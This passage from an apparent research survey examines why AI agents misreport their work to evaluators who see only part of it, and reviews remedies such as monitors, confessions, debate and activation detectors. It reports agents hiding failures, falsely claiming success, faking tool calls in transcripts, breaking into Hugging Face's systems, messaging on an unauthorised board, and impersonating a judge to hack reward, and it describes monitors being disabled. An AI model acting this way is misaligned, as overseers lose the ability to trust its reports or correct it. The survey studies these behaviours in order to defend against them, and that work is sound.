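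g > (k/n)c, or equivalently n > kc/g.

Suppose a reviewer checks 10 random steps, and hiding a failure gains the agent 1 unit of reward but brings a penalty of 20 if the reviewer catches it. Hiding then raises the agent's expected reward once the task has more than 200 steps. To deter it in a task of 1,000 steps, the reviewer would have to check 50 steps or raise the penalty to 100. The theorem about deceptive inflation doesn't cover random checks, but an agent that learns from average reward would still have this incentive.

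The evaluator's errors can also add up over a longer task. In the CUDA task with even odds of success, a suspicion of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, an agent that suppresses errors has a true value of 3, which the evaluator overestimates by 1.5. If a task consists of 20 such installations whose returns add up, and the evaluator is equally suspicious of each silent log, the true value is 60 and the overestimate is 30. The total overestimate is larger, but it is still half the true value.

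The error can grow faster if the work is useful only when every part of it works. Suppose an agent builds a program with 20 components, and each of its claims that a component works has a 95% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 claims are true is only 36%. A user who puts 95% trust in "everything works", which would be accurate for a single component, will overestimate the program's expected value by 59% of its full value.

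*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the OverclaimBench paper, suggests a simpler reason to expect these failures to grow. A harder or more tedious task takes more work to finish, but the paper points out that claiming to have finished it still takes little effort. If the training reward for a convincing claim stays the same, agents have more reason to make the claim without doing the work.

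### Ambiguity can grow or shrink

A longer task may also make it harder to infer the evaluator's values, even for a learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs. The CUDA task was ambiguous partly because a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator with or without suppressed errors, so the learner could assign more value to one version and less to the other and still match the feedback.

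Now suppose the agent installs 20 packages, each with its own rewards, and each success looks the same with or without suppression. The learner can make a separate change of this kind for each package, so the ambiguity has at least 20 free directions. But if the reward model uses one shared reward for all suppressed successes and one for all normal successes, these 20 directions reduce to one.

A greater variety of logs can also remove that direction, just as different levels of suspicion separated the outcomes behind the silent CUDA logs. If the evaluator thinks suppression is 50% likely behind one kind of success log and 20% likely behind another, the learner can infer the value of the outcome with and without suppression. Long tasks are more likely to produce this variety because the agent reaches similar states in different circumstances.

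Later steps may also reveal a failure that was hidden in an earlier log. If the agent lists its files an hour after a failed installation, leftover files could show that it had tried. The learner could then infer the value of a hidden failure from the cases where leftover files revealed it, and apply that value to logs without a file listing. This assumes that the evaluator considers the failure equally bad in both cases.

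Additional steps increase the ambiguity when they introduce new outcomes that the evaluator can't tell apart, and reduce it when they provide new evidence about earlier outcomes. A single free direction can be enough to make the learner choose the wrong policy, so the number of free directions doesn't determine how much value is at stake.

### Why a long record could expose failures

The calculation with 20 installations assumes that the evaluator's suspicion stays fixed, but a long record with no reported failures should make a careful evaluator more suspicious. Suppose the evaluator knows that the agent fails at 10% of its subtasks, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it hides every failure and a 90% chance that it reports every failure. An honest agent would report no failures in 50 subtasks only 0.5% of the time, whereas an agent that hides its failures would always report none. After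 seeing no reported failures in 50 subtasks, the evaluator should be 96% sure that the agent is hiding them.

If the agent hides its failures, the record conceals five of them on average. An evaluator who kept the original 10% estimate of the probability that the agent hides failures would expect 0.5 hidden failures. One who updated that probability would expect 4.8, which nearly corrects the overestimation.

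The evaluator can do this only if they know how often the agent fails. Suppose they also think there is a 10% chance that the agent is honest and fails only 1% of the time, which leaves an 80% chance that it is honest and fails at the usual rate. A clean record is then good evidence of a reliable agent as well as a dishonest one. The probability that the agent is hiding failures rises to only 61%, and the evaluator expects three hidden failures instead of 4.8. Developers release better models every few months, so evaluators may often be unsure whether a model with a clean record is hiding its failures or failing less often.

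Long tasks also leave more evidence. A failed installation may cause errors in later steps, and an agent that claimed success has to keep its account consistent with those errors. Suppose 1% of all steps contain evidence of the hidden failure. A reviewer who checks 10 steps at random then has about a 10% chance of finding evidence, whether the task has 500 steps or 50,000. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 20, hiding the failure is unprofitable whenever that chance is above 5%. The threshold of 200 steps therefore depends on the assumption that the failure is visible in only one step.

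A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR also concluded that the most capable models need to reason in readable language to solve hard problems, so harder work may expose more of an agent's plans. It found that companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behavior, although the systems varied in quality.

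### What monitors find in longer records

*StepShield* (2026) measured how early automated tools detected rogue behavior. The best tool, a language model acting as a judge, scored 0.71 on trajectories of 3–8 steps but 0.47 on those of 15–20 steps.

Two other papers tested methods for identifying the step that caused a failure. *DeFA*'s (2026) method found the exact step in 45.8% of trajectories with 11–32 steps, but only 17.2% of those with 33–130 steps. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the accuracy of existing methods fell from 35–50% on short trajectories to below 15% on long ones, while the paper's own method stayed above 20%.

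Part of the decline in these two papers is unavoidable, because a longer trajectory has more steps to choose from. A random guess would find the right step 3–9% of the time among 11–32 steps, and 1–3% of the time among 33–130. Relative to guessing, the method in *DeFA* may not have become worse. These tools are also given the fact that the agent failed, so their results show how hard it is to diagnose a known failure in a long record. An evaluator reading a false report first has to notice that there was a failure.

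*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tests the effect of missing evidence separately from the difficulty of using evidence that is present. In one condition, the researchers constructed agent trajectories so that the record contained no information about which of two cases had occurred. Monitors could only guess, and they were right about 50% of the time at every length from 2 to 64 turns. When the record contained enough evidence to distinguish the cases, the results depended on the monitor. Two of the seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short records did barely better than chance on long ones, and their performance on short records did not predict the drop.

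| Study | Task for the monitor | Result on shorter records | Result on longer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| *StepShield* | Detect rogue behavior early | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| *DeFA* | Find the step that caused a failure | 45.8% | 17.2% |
| *TRAJDEBUG*, existing methods | Find the critical error | 35–50% | Below 15% |
| *The Oversight Gap*, evidence missing | Distinguish two cases | About 50% | About 50% |

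Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive a limit on how much a monitor can gain from reading a model's reasoning. If δ is the gain in accuracy over an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt, then

δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

Here X is the prompt, Z is the reasoning, and Y is the behaviour the monitor is looking for. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the behaviour beyond what the prompt does. If I is 0.005, the reasoning can improve accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Doubling the length of the reasoning doesn't raise this limit if the extra text has nothing to do with the behaviour.

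Additional text can never hurt an ideal monitor, but real monitors may misinterpret the text or fail to recognise the behaviour, and irrelevant text can make this worse. In *StepShield*, the judge scored 0.59 when given the previous five steps and 0.55 when given the entire history.

Monitors that read every step also have more chances to raise false alarms on longer tasks. If a monitor wrongly flags one honest step in 1,000, it will flag 2% of honest 20-step runs but 63% of honest 1,000-step runs. The developer then has to investigate more honest runs or make the monitor less sensitive, which would let more hidden failures through.

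The evidence is mixed on whether length makes an agent's reasoning harder to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that allowing a small model to write longer responses during training made its behaviour harder to monitor from its reasoning in most of the domains tested. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) found that monitoring generally worked better on longer agent trajectories, which suggests that concealment becomes harder to sustain. Both results could be true of the same model, because the first concerns the response length allowed during training and the second concerns the length of finished runs.

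### False success on harder tasks

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) offers the closest evidence on misreporting. It studies agents that claim to have completed a task when they haven't. In AppWorld, one of the paper's two benchmarks, coding agents run errands in email, shopping and other everyday apps. The agent finishes by recording "success" or "fail" in a database, and automatic tests check what it actually did.

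In 1,879 failed attempts where the agent recorded a result, it claimed success 75.8% of the time. The share fell as tasks got harder, from 88.2% at the first level of difficulty to 76.0% at the second and 70.1% at the third. Among failures, this seems to count against growth, but agents also fail more often on longer tasks, so false claims of success could still become more common overall. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 each time the number of dependent steps doubled, from 2 to 32. Shortening the context available to the agent made success fall faster.

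We can combine the two results to see how the number of false claims might change. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on 2-step tasks, four doublings in length would lower its success rate to 61% at 32 steps.

| | 2 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail | 10% | 39% |
| Failures reported as successes | 88.2% | 70.1% |
| All attempts that end in a false claim | 8.8% | 27.5% |

False claims would triple even though the agent admitted a larger share of its failures. This is an extrapolation that combines different benchmarks and treats Advani's easiest and hardest tasks as if they had 2 and 32 steps. His AppWorld data also come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. But the calculation shows that users won't necessarily receive fewer false reports when agents misreport a smaller share of their failures.

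Agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps on the easiest tasks and 51 on the hardest. Agents that admitted failure averaged 34 on the hardest tasks. Advani found that language models judging these records treated long and complex sequences of calls as evidence of success, even when none of the calls had changed anything. Training on such judgments could reward an agent for making unnecessary calls, and longer tasks would give it more opportunity to do so.

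The judges did little better than chance on these records. They also did poorly on Advani's other benchmark, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with newer models. A reviewer with time to check 10% of those conversations would catch about 10% of the false claims by choosing at random, 13% by letting the best judge choose, and 72% by using a simple classifier trained on the wording of the conversations. The calculation with random checks may therefore be too pessimistic about a reviewer who has a good way to choose what to check. However, half of the conversations the classifier flagged were false alarms, and it worked less well on a different kind of customer service.

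The customer-service results also bear on autonomy, which can differ between tasks of the same length. In the airline and retail conversations, only the agent could change the records, and it falsely claimed success in 45% of its airline failures and 48% of its retail failures. In the telecom conversations, the simulated user could check the state of the system independently, and the agent falsely claimed success in 3% of its failures. Agents may misreport less when the other party can see the result, but Advani warns that telecom was the only domain of this kind. It included just 15 false claims and also differed from the other domains in other ways.

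### Agents that report to other agents

In a longer task, an agent may divide the work among sub-agents. The lead agent sees only their reports unless it opens their logs or repeats their work, and the user sees only the lead agent's report. If a sub-agent would write the same report whether its subtask succeeded or failed, the lead agent can't tell from the report which happened, so it can't tell the user either. Each additional layer of sub-agents can lose more information, which the agents above can't recover from the reports alone.

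Suppose sub-agents fail at 10 of 100 subtasks and report half of those failures to the lead agent. If the lead agent passes on 80% of those five reports, the user learns of four failures. Even if it passed on all five, the other five failures would remain hidden, so training only the lead agent to be honest wouldn't solve the problem.

The basic theory assumes that the agent can see everything, but a lead agent can't. The equation J_obs = J + Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ still holds if we treat the lead agent and its sub-agents as a single policy. If the developer trains the whole system on the user's ratings, a sub-agent's hidden failure raises the reward for all of them, even when the lead agent honestly reports what it was told. If the developer instead rewards sub-agents according to the lead agent's judgment, the lead agent becomes an evaluator with a partial view, and its sub-agents have an incentive to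 mislead it.

Delegation doesn't have to make observation worse. A lead agent can read logs that a person wouldn't have time for, and in OverclaimBench, requiring agents to delegate reduced the overall share of misleading reports, though it increased the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports. The benchmark doesn't show whether lead agents knew about the gaps they didn't report, because it counts a file as touched if any sub-agent opened it. A study of nested reporting would need to record what each agent saw before it wrote its report.

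A failed security evaluation shows how much communication evaluators may have to review. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours.

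An evaluator who reads the full transcript may still see only part of what happened if the agent can alter it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, citing METR's investigation, reports that agents that expected the scorer to inspect their trajectories tested ways to tamper with the transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The evaluation was unusual, so it doesn't show how often agents tamper with records in ordinary work.

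### Measuring the effect of length

No published study appears to vary only the length of a task and measure how often agents misreport their work. OverclaimBench's five folders range from about 17,000 to 381,000 tokens, but they also contain different kinds of work. Studies have found that agents succeed less often on longer tasks and that several monitors perform worse on longer records. The claim that longer tasks make agents more likely to misreport a given piece of work is still an extrapolation.

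Reports on longer tasks could contain errors more often because they make more claims, even if each claim were no more likely to be wrong. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of work reports, which contained about six checkable claims on average. If every claim were equally likely to be wrong and errors were independent, this would imply an error rate of about 7.5% per claim. At that rate, 79% of reports with 20 claims would contain an error. A study that measured only the share of reports with an error would therefore find a large increase, even with no change in accuracy per claim.

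A better experiment would give an agent 5, 20 or 80 subtasks of the same kind and difficulty, and compare its report on each subtask with the record of what it did. If the rate of misreporting per subtask stayed constant, longer tasks would have more misreports only because they have more subtasks. If the rate rose, the researchers could add irrelevant text to the shorter tasks to test whether the amount of text or the number of subtasks was responsible. They would also need evaluators to rate the work from the final reports alone, because the effect on training depends on how much of the reports evaluators believe.

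## Ways to give evaluators a fuller or later view

The simplest remedy for a partial view is to show evaluators the rest of what the agent did. The robot hand stopped fooling evaluators once OpenAI added lines to the scene that made depth visible. But an agent's record can be thousands of lines long, so a developer has to decide how much of it to check and who should check it.

### A few full inspections and many cheap ones

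A developer might pay $1 for a judgment from someone who has read an agent's full log, or 10 cents for one from someone who has read only the final report. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studied how to divide a budget between accurate and unreliable judgments, or labels, at these prices. Its tasks were yes-or-no questions about short texts, not agents' logs. The expensive labels were the correct answers, and the cheap ones came from a small language model. Mallen and Belrose trained a larger model, Llama 3 8B, on the cheap labels and then on the expensive ones.

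| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With a budget of $257, the best mix is about 1,220 cheap labels and 135 expensive ones. Cheap labels improve the model quickly at first, but once it has learned most of what it can from them, extra money improves it more when spent on more accurate labels.

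These results may not carry over to evaluators who consistently miss certain failures. Suppose 5% of an agent's runs hide a failure that the final report doesn't mention. About 61 of the 1,220 cheap labels would then mark a failure as a success, while the 135 full inspections would catch about seven hidden failures. Training on the inspections last gives those seven more influence, but nobody has tested whether that is enough to correct for the wrong labels. Mallen and Belrose also tried using the expensive labels on the cases where the model was least certain, which raised accuracy on a $257 budget from 77% to 79%. That probably wouldn't find many hidden failures, because a model trained on convincing reports may assign high confidence to false ones.

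The learner would need fewer full inspections if it were also given the evaluator's beliefs. In the CUDA task, the learner still couldn't distinguish stopping from a hidden failure, or a normal success from one with errors suppressed. Evaluators could resolve both ambiguities by repeatedly comparing the full records of just those two pairs.

### Feedback after the consequences

Evaluators can also wait to see how the work turned out. Waiting is slow, and exposing people to real harm to collect training data is unethical, so *RLHS* proposes simulating the outcome and asking for feedback afterwards.

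The paper separates two ways of valuing an interaction. The foresight value is the utility the user expects after talking to the agent, which the agent can raise by making the user too optimistic. The hindsight value is the average utility over outcomes from a simulator that doesn't see what the agent told the user. The simulator may be wrong about the world, but its mistakes don't depend on what the agent said, so the agent gains nothing by misleading the user.

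In the main experiment, a chatbot helped simulated shoppers choose among three products. Only the chatbot could see a table of their features. The shopper's utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on whether the shopper could have found it cheaper. Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction, but utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback told the shopper that none of the three had it.

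The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots that they had trained in these two ways.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Ordinary ratings would miss the problem because, as the first row shows, people were almost equally happy with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought.

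Hindsight helps only if the outcome reveals what the agent hid. In the study with people, buyers learned whether the product met their needs, but people who bought nothing got no further information, so this feedback would not expose a chatbot that talked shoppers out of good purchases. The simulator also needs accurate information. The researchers had written the product tables, so they could look up whether a television had 8K. For a coding agent, the simulator would have to run the code, because the agent's report alone could leave out the same things the evaluator couldn't see.

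A later view can also improve an agent's work without making its report honest. For example, the agent's bug fixes work 60% of the time and are worth 10 when they do. If evaluators rate it after running the program, claiming success without doing anything scores 0 instead of 9, and attempting the fix scores 6 on average, whether or not the report is true. Honest reporting scores higher only if the simulation includes what the user does next. If the user releases broken code because of a false report and loses 10, lying about failures lowers the average to 2.

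Long tasks make this harder, and the paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages.

### Asking what the agent knows

An agent often has information about its work that its evaluators lack, so developers could ask it for that information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an AI system that guards a diamond. A prediction model forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the system chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. One plan might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the model has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The problem is how to train the model to report that information.

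Christiano and colleagues think extra cameras are sensible but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool every camera. Instead, they consider training a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on simple cases where they know the answer.

Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator puts the information in the prediction model into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person who watched the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, which is when the answer matters most. If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

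Ordinary RLHF has the same difficulty. If we asked a human simulator how good the work behind a silent CUDA log was, it would give the evaluator's estimate, G_obs, whatever the agent had done.

Better training data can help. One person could secretly tamper with the vault while another watches, then supply the correct answers. A reporter that imitated the watcher would lose reward. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the reporter could instead imitate a very careful watcher who checks for every trick people can think of. That reporter would pass all these tests and still miss a trick that depends on physics nobody understands.

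"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects any method that fails in some conceivable case, because it seeks one that works however capable models become. That standard is too strict for judging whether a method would help now. Many of the false reports in earlier sections concern simple facts that a person with the log can check, such as whether the agent opened a file. Developers could therefore plant failures whose details they know and reward agents for reporting them. The vault problem becomes relevant when no record or inspector could settle the answer.

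### Confessions with their own reward

An agent's final report has to both inform the evaluator and earn approval, and these aims conflict when the work has gone badly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI separated the two aims in 2025 by training models to write a confession after the main answer and rewarding its honesty independently of task performance. The trained models rarely failed to confess misbehavior.

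A calculation with invented rewards shows why an agent might confess honestly. In the bug-fixing example, a false "tests passed" earns 9 more than an admission of failure. A penalty of 1 for lying would not outweigh that gain, even if the grader caught every lie. Now suppose the agent keeps whatever its main report earned and then writes a confession. An honest confession earns 1, and a false denial earns 1 unless the grader detects it, which happens with probability d. A false denial therefore earns 1 − d on average, so confessing earns more whenever d is above zero.

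The advantage disappears if a confession affects the agent's other rewards. If a developer used confessions to find and penalise bad answers, the agent would again have a reason to hide its faults. The grader must also detect at least some false denials of each kind of fault. If it never detects them for one kind, denying that fault earns as much as confessing it, and the agent may learn to confess only the faults that graders can find.

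Li and colleagues point out that confession also can't reveal a fault the model doesn't recognise, such as an error it missed in a proof it certified. If a model notices 70 of its 100 failures and confesses to 90% of those, the developer learns of 63. Even if the model confessed to every failure it noticed, the developer would learn of only 70. Rewarding honesty can't reveal the other 30, though teaching the model to check its work might help it find some of them.

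Training the same weights to confess and to do the task could, in theory, make the model worse at the task. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reviewer in a small set of added weights that is switched off while the model works. The paper also describes research by another group, who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models also became more likely to admit hidden objectives, which suggests that some of the honesty carries over to situations they weren't trained on.

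### Training a monitor against the agent

Instead of relying on the agent's honesty, Li and colleagues train a second model to expose it. Their method is a game with two players and a referee. The agent does the task and receives the reward R_obs that an evaluator with a partial view would give. The monitor reads the full trajectory and either accuses the agent of a particular deception or reports that it found none. A fixed model, the verifier, checks the monitor's claim and gives it a score V:

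- c if the monitor correctly exposes a deception,
- 0 if it correctly reports that there was none,
- −c otherwise, for example if it invents a deception or misses a real one.

The monitor's payoff is V, and the agent's is R_obs − λV, where λ sets the size of the penalty. With a perfect verifier, the monitor does best by being accurate. The agent then does best without deception if some truly optimal policy π* is free of deception and every deceptive policy π satisfies

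λ · (average verified score against π) > [J_obs(π) − J(π)] − [J_obs(π*) − J(π*)].

The right-hand side is the evaluation error that π gains over π*. In the CUDA task with even odds of success, a suspicion of 0.5 and a concealment penalty of 1, suppressing errors gains 1.5 in evaluation error over honest logging. Suppression hides a failure in half of all runs, so the condition is 0.5λc > 1.5, or λc > 3. In practice, any λc above 2 would be enough, because suppression scores only 1 higher on J_obs. The condition is stricter than necessary because it ignores the true value that suppression loses.

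A real verifier makes mistakes. Let ε be the largest amount by which its average score for any claim differs from the correct score. Li and colleagues show that the monitor still has an incentive to be accurate if ε < c/2 and the penalty on the agent is large enough. For example, suppose the agent did nothing wrong and c is 1. Reporting no deception should score 0, and a false accusation should score −1. If ε is 0.4, the correct report scores at least −0.4 on average and the accusation at most −0.6, so the correct report still scores higher. If ε is 0.6, the accusation can score higher, and the monitor could learn to make false accusations.

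Training alternates between the players. The agent completes some tasks, and the monitor writes claims that name the suspected behavior, quote the evidence and explain how the two are connected. A program first checks that the quotations appear in the record, and the verifier then judges whether they support the claim. Both players learn from the resulting scores, but the monitor learns faster so that it can keep up with the agent's latest tactics. A negative score penalizes the monitor but doesn't add to the agent's reward.

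Li and colleagues started with agents that had learned to deceive through ordinary reinforcement learning. In the role-playing task, the agent has a bad motive or a mistake to hide, and the user asks about it. In the search and shopping tasks, the agent can take forbidden shortcuts. The table compares ordinary training with two versions of the method, one that keeps the monitor fixed and one that trains the monitor.

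| Task and measure | Agent | Ordinary training | Fixed monitor | Trained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, deceptive answers | Gemma 3 4B | 93% | 60% | 6% |
| | Qwen3 4B | 77% | 22% | 9% |
| | Qwen3 8B | 31% | 97% | 7% |
| Search, success without the shortcut | Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 21% | 38% |
| | Qwen3 4B | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| | Qwen3 8B | 0% | 38% | 47% |
| Shopping, success without the shortcuts | Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 0% | 67% |
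| | Qwen3 4B | 2% | 14% | 80% |
| | Qwen3 8B | 0% | 81% | 86% |

Training the monitor mattered most in role-playing, where the agent deceives with words and can keep rephrasing them. Agents facing other fixed monitors learned to invent respectable motives, or to admit a mistake while claiming that deliberate harm was an accident. In the shopping task, where the offence is using a particular tool, a fixed monitor did almost as well as a trained one when monitoring the largest agent.

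The researchers also used a monitor with 3 billion parameters to oversee the agent with 8 billion. The results changed little, with 6% deceptive answers in role-playing, 48% success in search and 85% in shopping. This is encouraging for overseeing agents more capable than their monitors, but the verifier in that test still had 8 billion parameters, as many as the agent. All of the agents had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and the forbidden tools were easy to define.

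The evidence about verifier error is also weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues estimate ε at 0.18c to 0.49c for the complete method, just inside the limit, by doubling the verifier's average rate of rejecting valid accusations. But the theorem concerns worst-case error. If a verifier always missed one rare kind of deception, its average error could be low and the agent could still learn to specialise in that deception.

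### Debate before a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, also used a model as a critic, but had a judge read both sides. One model plays two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice solves a mathematics problem, and Bob argues that her solution is wrong. The judge, a smaller model that doesn't change during training, reads the problem, Alice's written solution and Bob's critique, but not either player's private reasoning. Alice's reward is the share of eight judgments in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share.

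Because the problems have known answers, the researchers could measure the judge's accuracy throughout training. With no critic, accuracy fell steadily while Alice's reward kept rising. Alice had learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob's critiques, the judge's accuracy stayed stable for much longer.

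Alice's best accuracy improved only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that her accuracy didn't fall afterwards. A developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak accuracy is safer than one whose accuracy later falls.

Debate needed a limit on critique length, because when Bob could write as much as he liked, his critiques grew longer and the judge sided with him almost every time. Capping critiques at 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain subtle errors. With a weaker judge, Bob began inventing quotations, and giving Alice a second turn to reply restored much of the lost accuracy. Training was also slower, partly because only half of it went into solving problems.

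This experiment addresses a lack of competence or attention, because the judge could already read the whole solution and Bob saw no more of Alice's work than the judge did. In the CUDA task, if Bob read only the silent log, he could argue that it might hide a failure, but he couldn't show that it did. He would need the full record so that he could quote the failed command. Debate would then let the evaluator check one line instead of thousands, though nobody has yet tested this version on long agent tasks.

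### Activity logs and detectors inside the model

An agent that loses track of what it did might report more accurately if it could consult an automatic log. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) tested this with agents that act without authorisation and then misreport what they did. Some agents asked for permission after acting, as if the action were still pending. When the request was refused, they reported that they hadn't been able to proceed. After such requests, 70% of reports were false, compared with 8% otherwise.

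In these cases, adding the true activity log to the agent's context just before it wrote its report lowered the share of false reports only from 80% to 71%. The agents already had the facts in context, so lost context can't explain most of these reports. Claims to have read unopened files may have a different cause.

A log is more useful to the evaluator than to the agent. Fayyazi and colleagues had a language model compare the reports with a log kept by the environment. In a separate check, the model flagged 86–87% of the false reports, and 89–91% of the reports it flagged were false. But the agent must not be able to alter the log. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents had faked tool calls in some of their transcripts.

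Researchers can also check a model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it runs, for signs of misbehavior. Fayyazi and colleagues trained a detector that takes a weighted sum of these numbers just before the agent acts. When comparing a randomly chosen violation with a randomly chosen other action, the detector scored the violation higher about 94% of the time. It was less accurate just before a report, scoring a false report above an honest one about 75% of the time. Monitors that read the agent's text often did as well or better. The detector's main advantage came when the researchers pressured the agents to keep their intentions out of their written reasoning, since the detector doesn't rely on what the agent writes.

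They then used the detector to stop actions before they happened. The first time the detector flagged an action, the system altered the model's activations and had the model try again. After that, flagged actions needed approval. In episodes that resumed just before a violation, one model's violation rate fell from 70% to 9%, and it still completed its authorised work. Across three model families, the share of episodes with a misreported violation fell from 10% to 1%.

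This method reduces false reports by leaving agents with less to lie about. It would do little for a review in which the agent falsely claims to have read 240 files, because the fault is an omission and there is no action to block.

In Xu and colleagues' MCAIR method, a detector estimates the risk of a false completion claim from the agent's activations at the first step, the most recent steps and the current one. If the risk is too high, the agent has to check its record and revise its report. This reduced false completion reports by an average of 40.6% in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Telling the agent that something may be wrong could work better than just giving it a log, but the two studies don't settle this because they used different models and tasks.

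Both methods require access to the model's activations, which customers of a proprietary model don't have. They also leave the model's weights unchanged. If developers rewarded agents for low scores on a detector, training could select for activations that the detector misclassifies, just as agents learned to write text that fixed monitors failed to flag.

### Missing information and needless proof

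Some of these remedies tell the evaluator something they couldn't have known, while others help them use what they already have.

| Remedy | New information for the evaluator | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Full inspections | The rest of the record, for some runs | Inspecting enough runs with hidden failures |
| Hindsight simulation | The outcome | A simulator that knows the true state |
| Confessions | Faults that the agent recognises | A grader who can detect some false denials |
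| Agent-monitor game | None, but verified deceptions lower the reward | Evidence in the record |
| Debate, as tested | None beyond what the judge can read | A critic who argues about real errors |
| Activity logs | What the agent did | A log that the agent can't alter |
| Activation detectors | A warning that a violation or false report is likely | Access to the model's activations |

The agent-monitor game lies between the two groups. The monitor reads the whole trajectory, but its findings affect the agent's reward only through a penalty for deception, so they don't raise the reward for good work that the evaluator underrates. The table shows how this affects overjustification in the CUDA task with a success probability of 0.1. It gives each policy's score with a concealment penalty of 1 and a further penalty λc of 2 whenever the monitor exposes a hidden failure.

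| After installing the drivers | True value | Score at suspicion 0.1 | Score at suspicion 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0.4 | −4.4 |
| Attempt CUDA, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Attempt CUDA, suppress errors | −3.4 | −0.34 | −4.66 |

With a trusting evaluator, the monitor penalises hiding failures enough that stopping, the best policy, now scores highest. The agent still makes a wasteful attempt in full view if the evaluator is suspicious, and the monitor doesn't penalise this because it deceives no one. The agent switches from stopping to making the attempt when the evaluator's suspicion reaches about 58%. Evaluators who introduce a monitor should therefore also become more trusting, or the agent will keep wasting effort on proof they no longer need.

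The monitor may also miss deceptive inflation that involves no false statement. In the NumPy task at a trust of 0.9, an agent scores highest by skipping the installation and letting the evaluator assume it succeeded. The agent avoids the penalty unless the verifier counts that silence as deception. A full inspection would show that NumPy was missing. It would also confirm that a quiet installation had succeeded, without the long record the evaluator dislikes, so it would remove the incentive for overjustification.

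Hindsight has a similar advantage when the outcome is enough to show success, since an evaluator who sees a program run doesn't need proof that the agent installed it. Confessions create a different risk, because an agent rewarded for admitting faults may list dozens of trivial ones. That wastes the evaluator's time, but it isn't overjustification, which requires correcting an underestimate.

Debate probably gives agents the strongest incentive to prove more than they need to. In the mathematics experiment, Bob learned to attack steps that Alice had skipped and to complain about ambiguities in the problem, and by the end of training he seldom conceded that she was right. An agent facing such a critic has a reason to justify every step in advance, even when the evaluator would have accepted a shorter account. Kenton and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, not how long they took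 to read, so their results don't show whether agents did this. Applying the critic's word limit to the solution as well would discourage needless proof, but could also cut steps that the judge needs.
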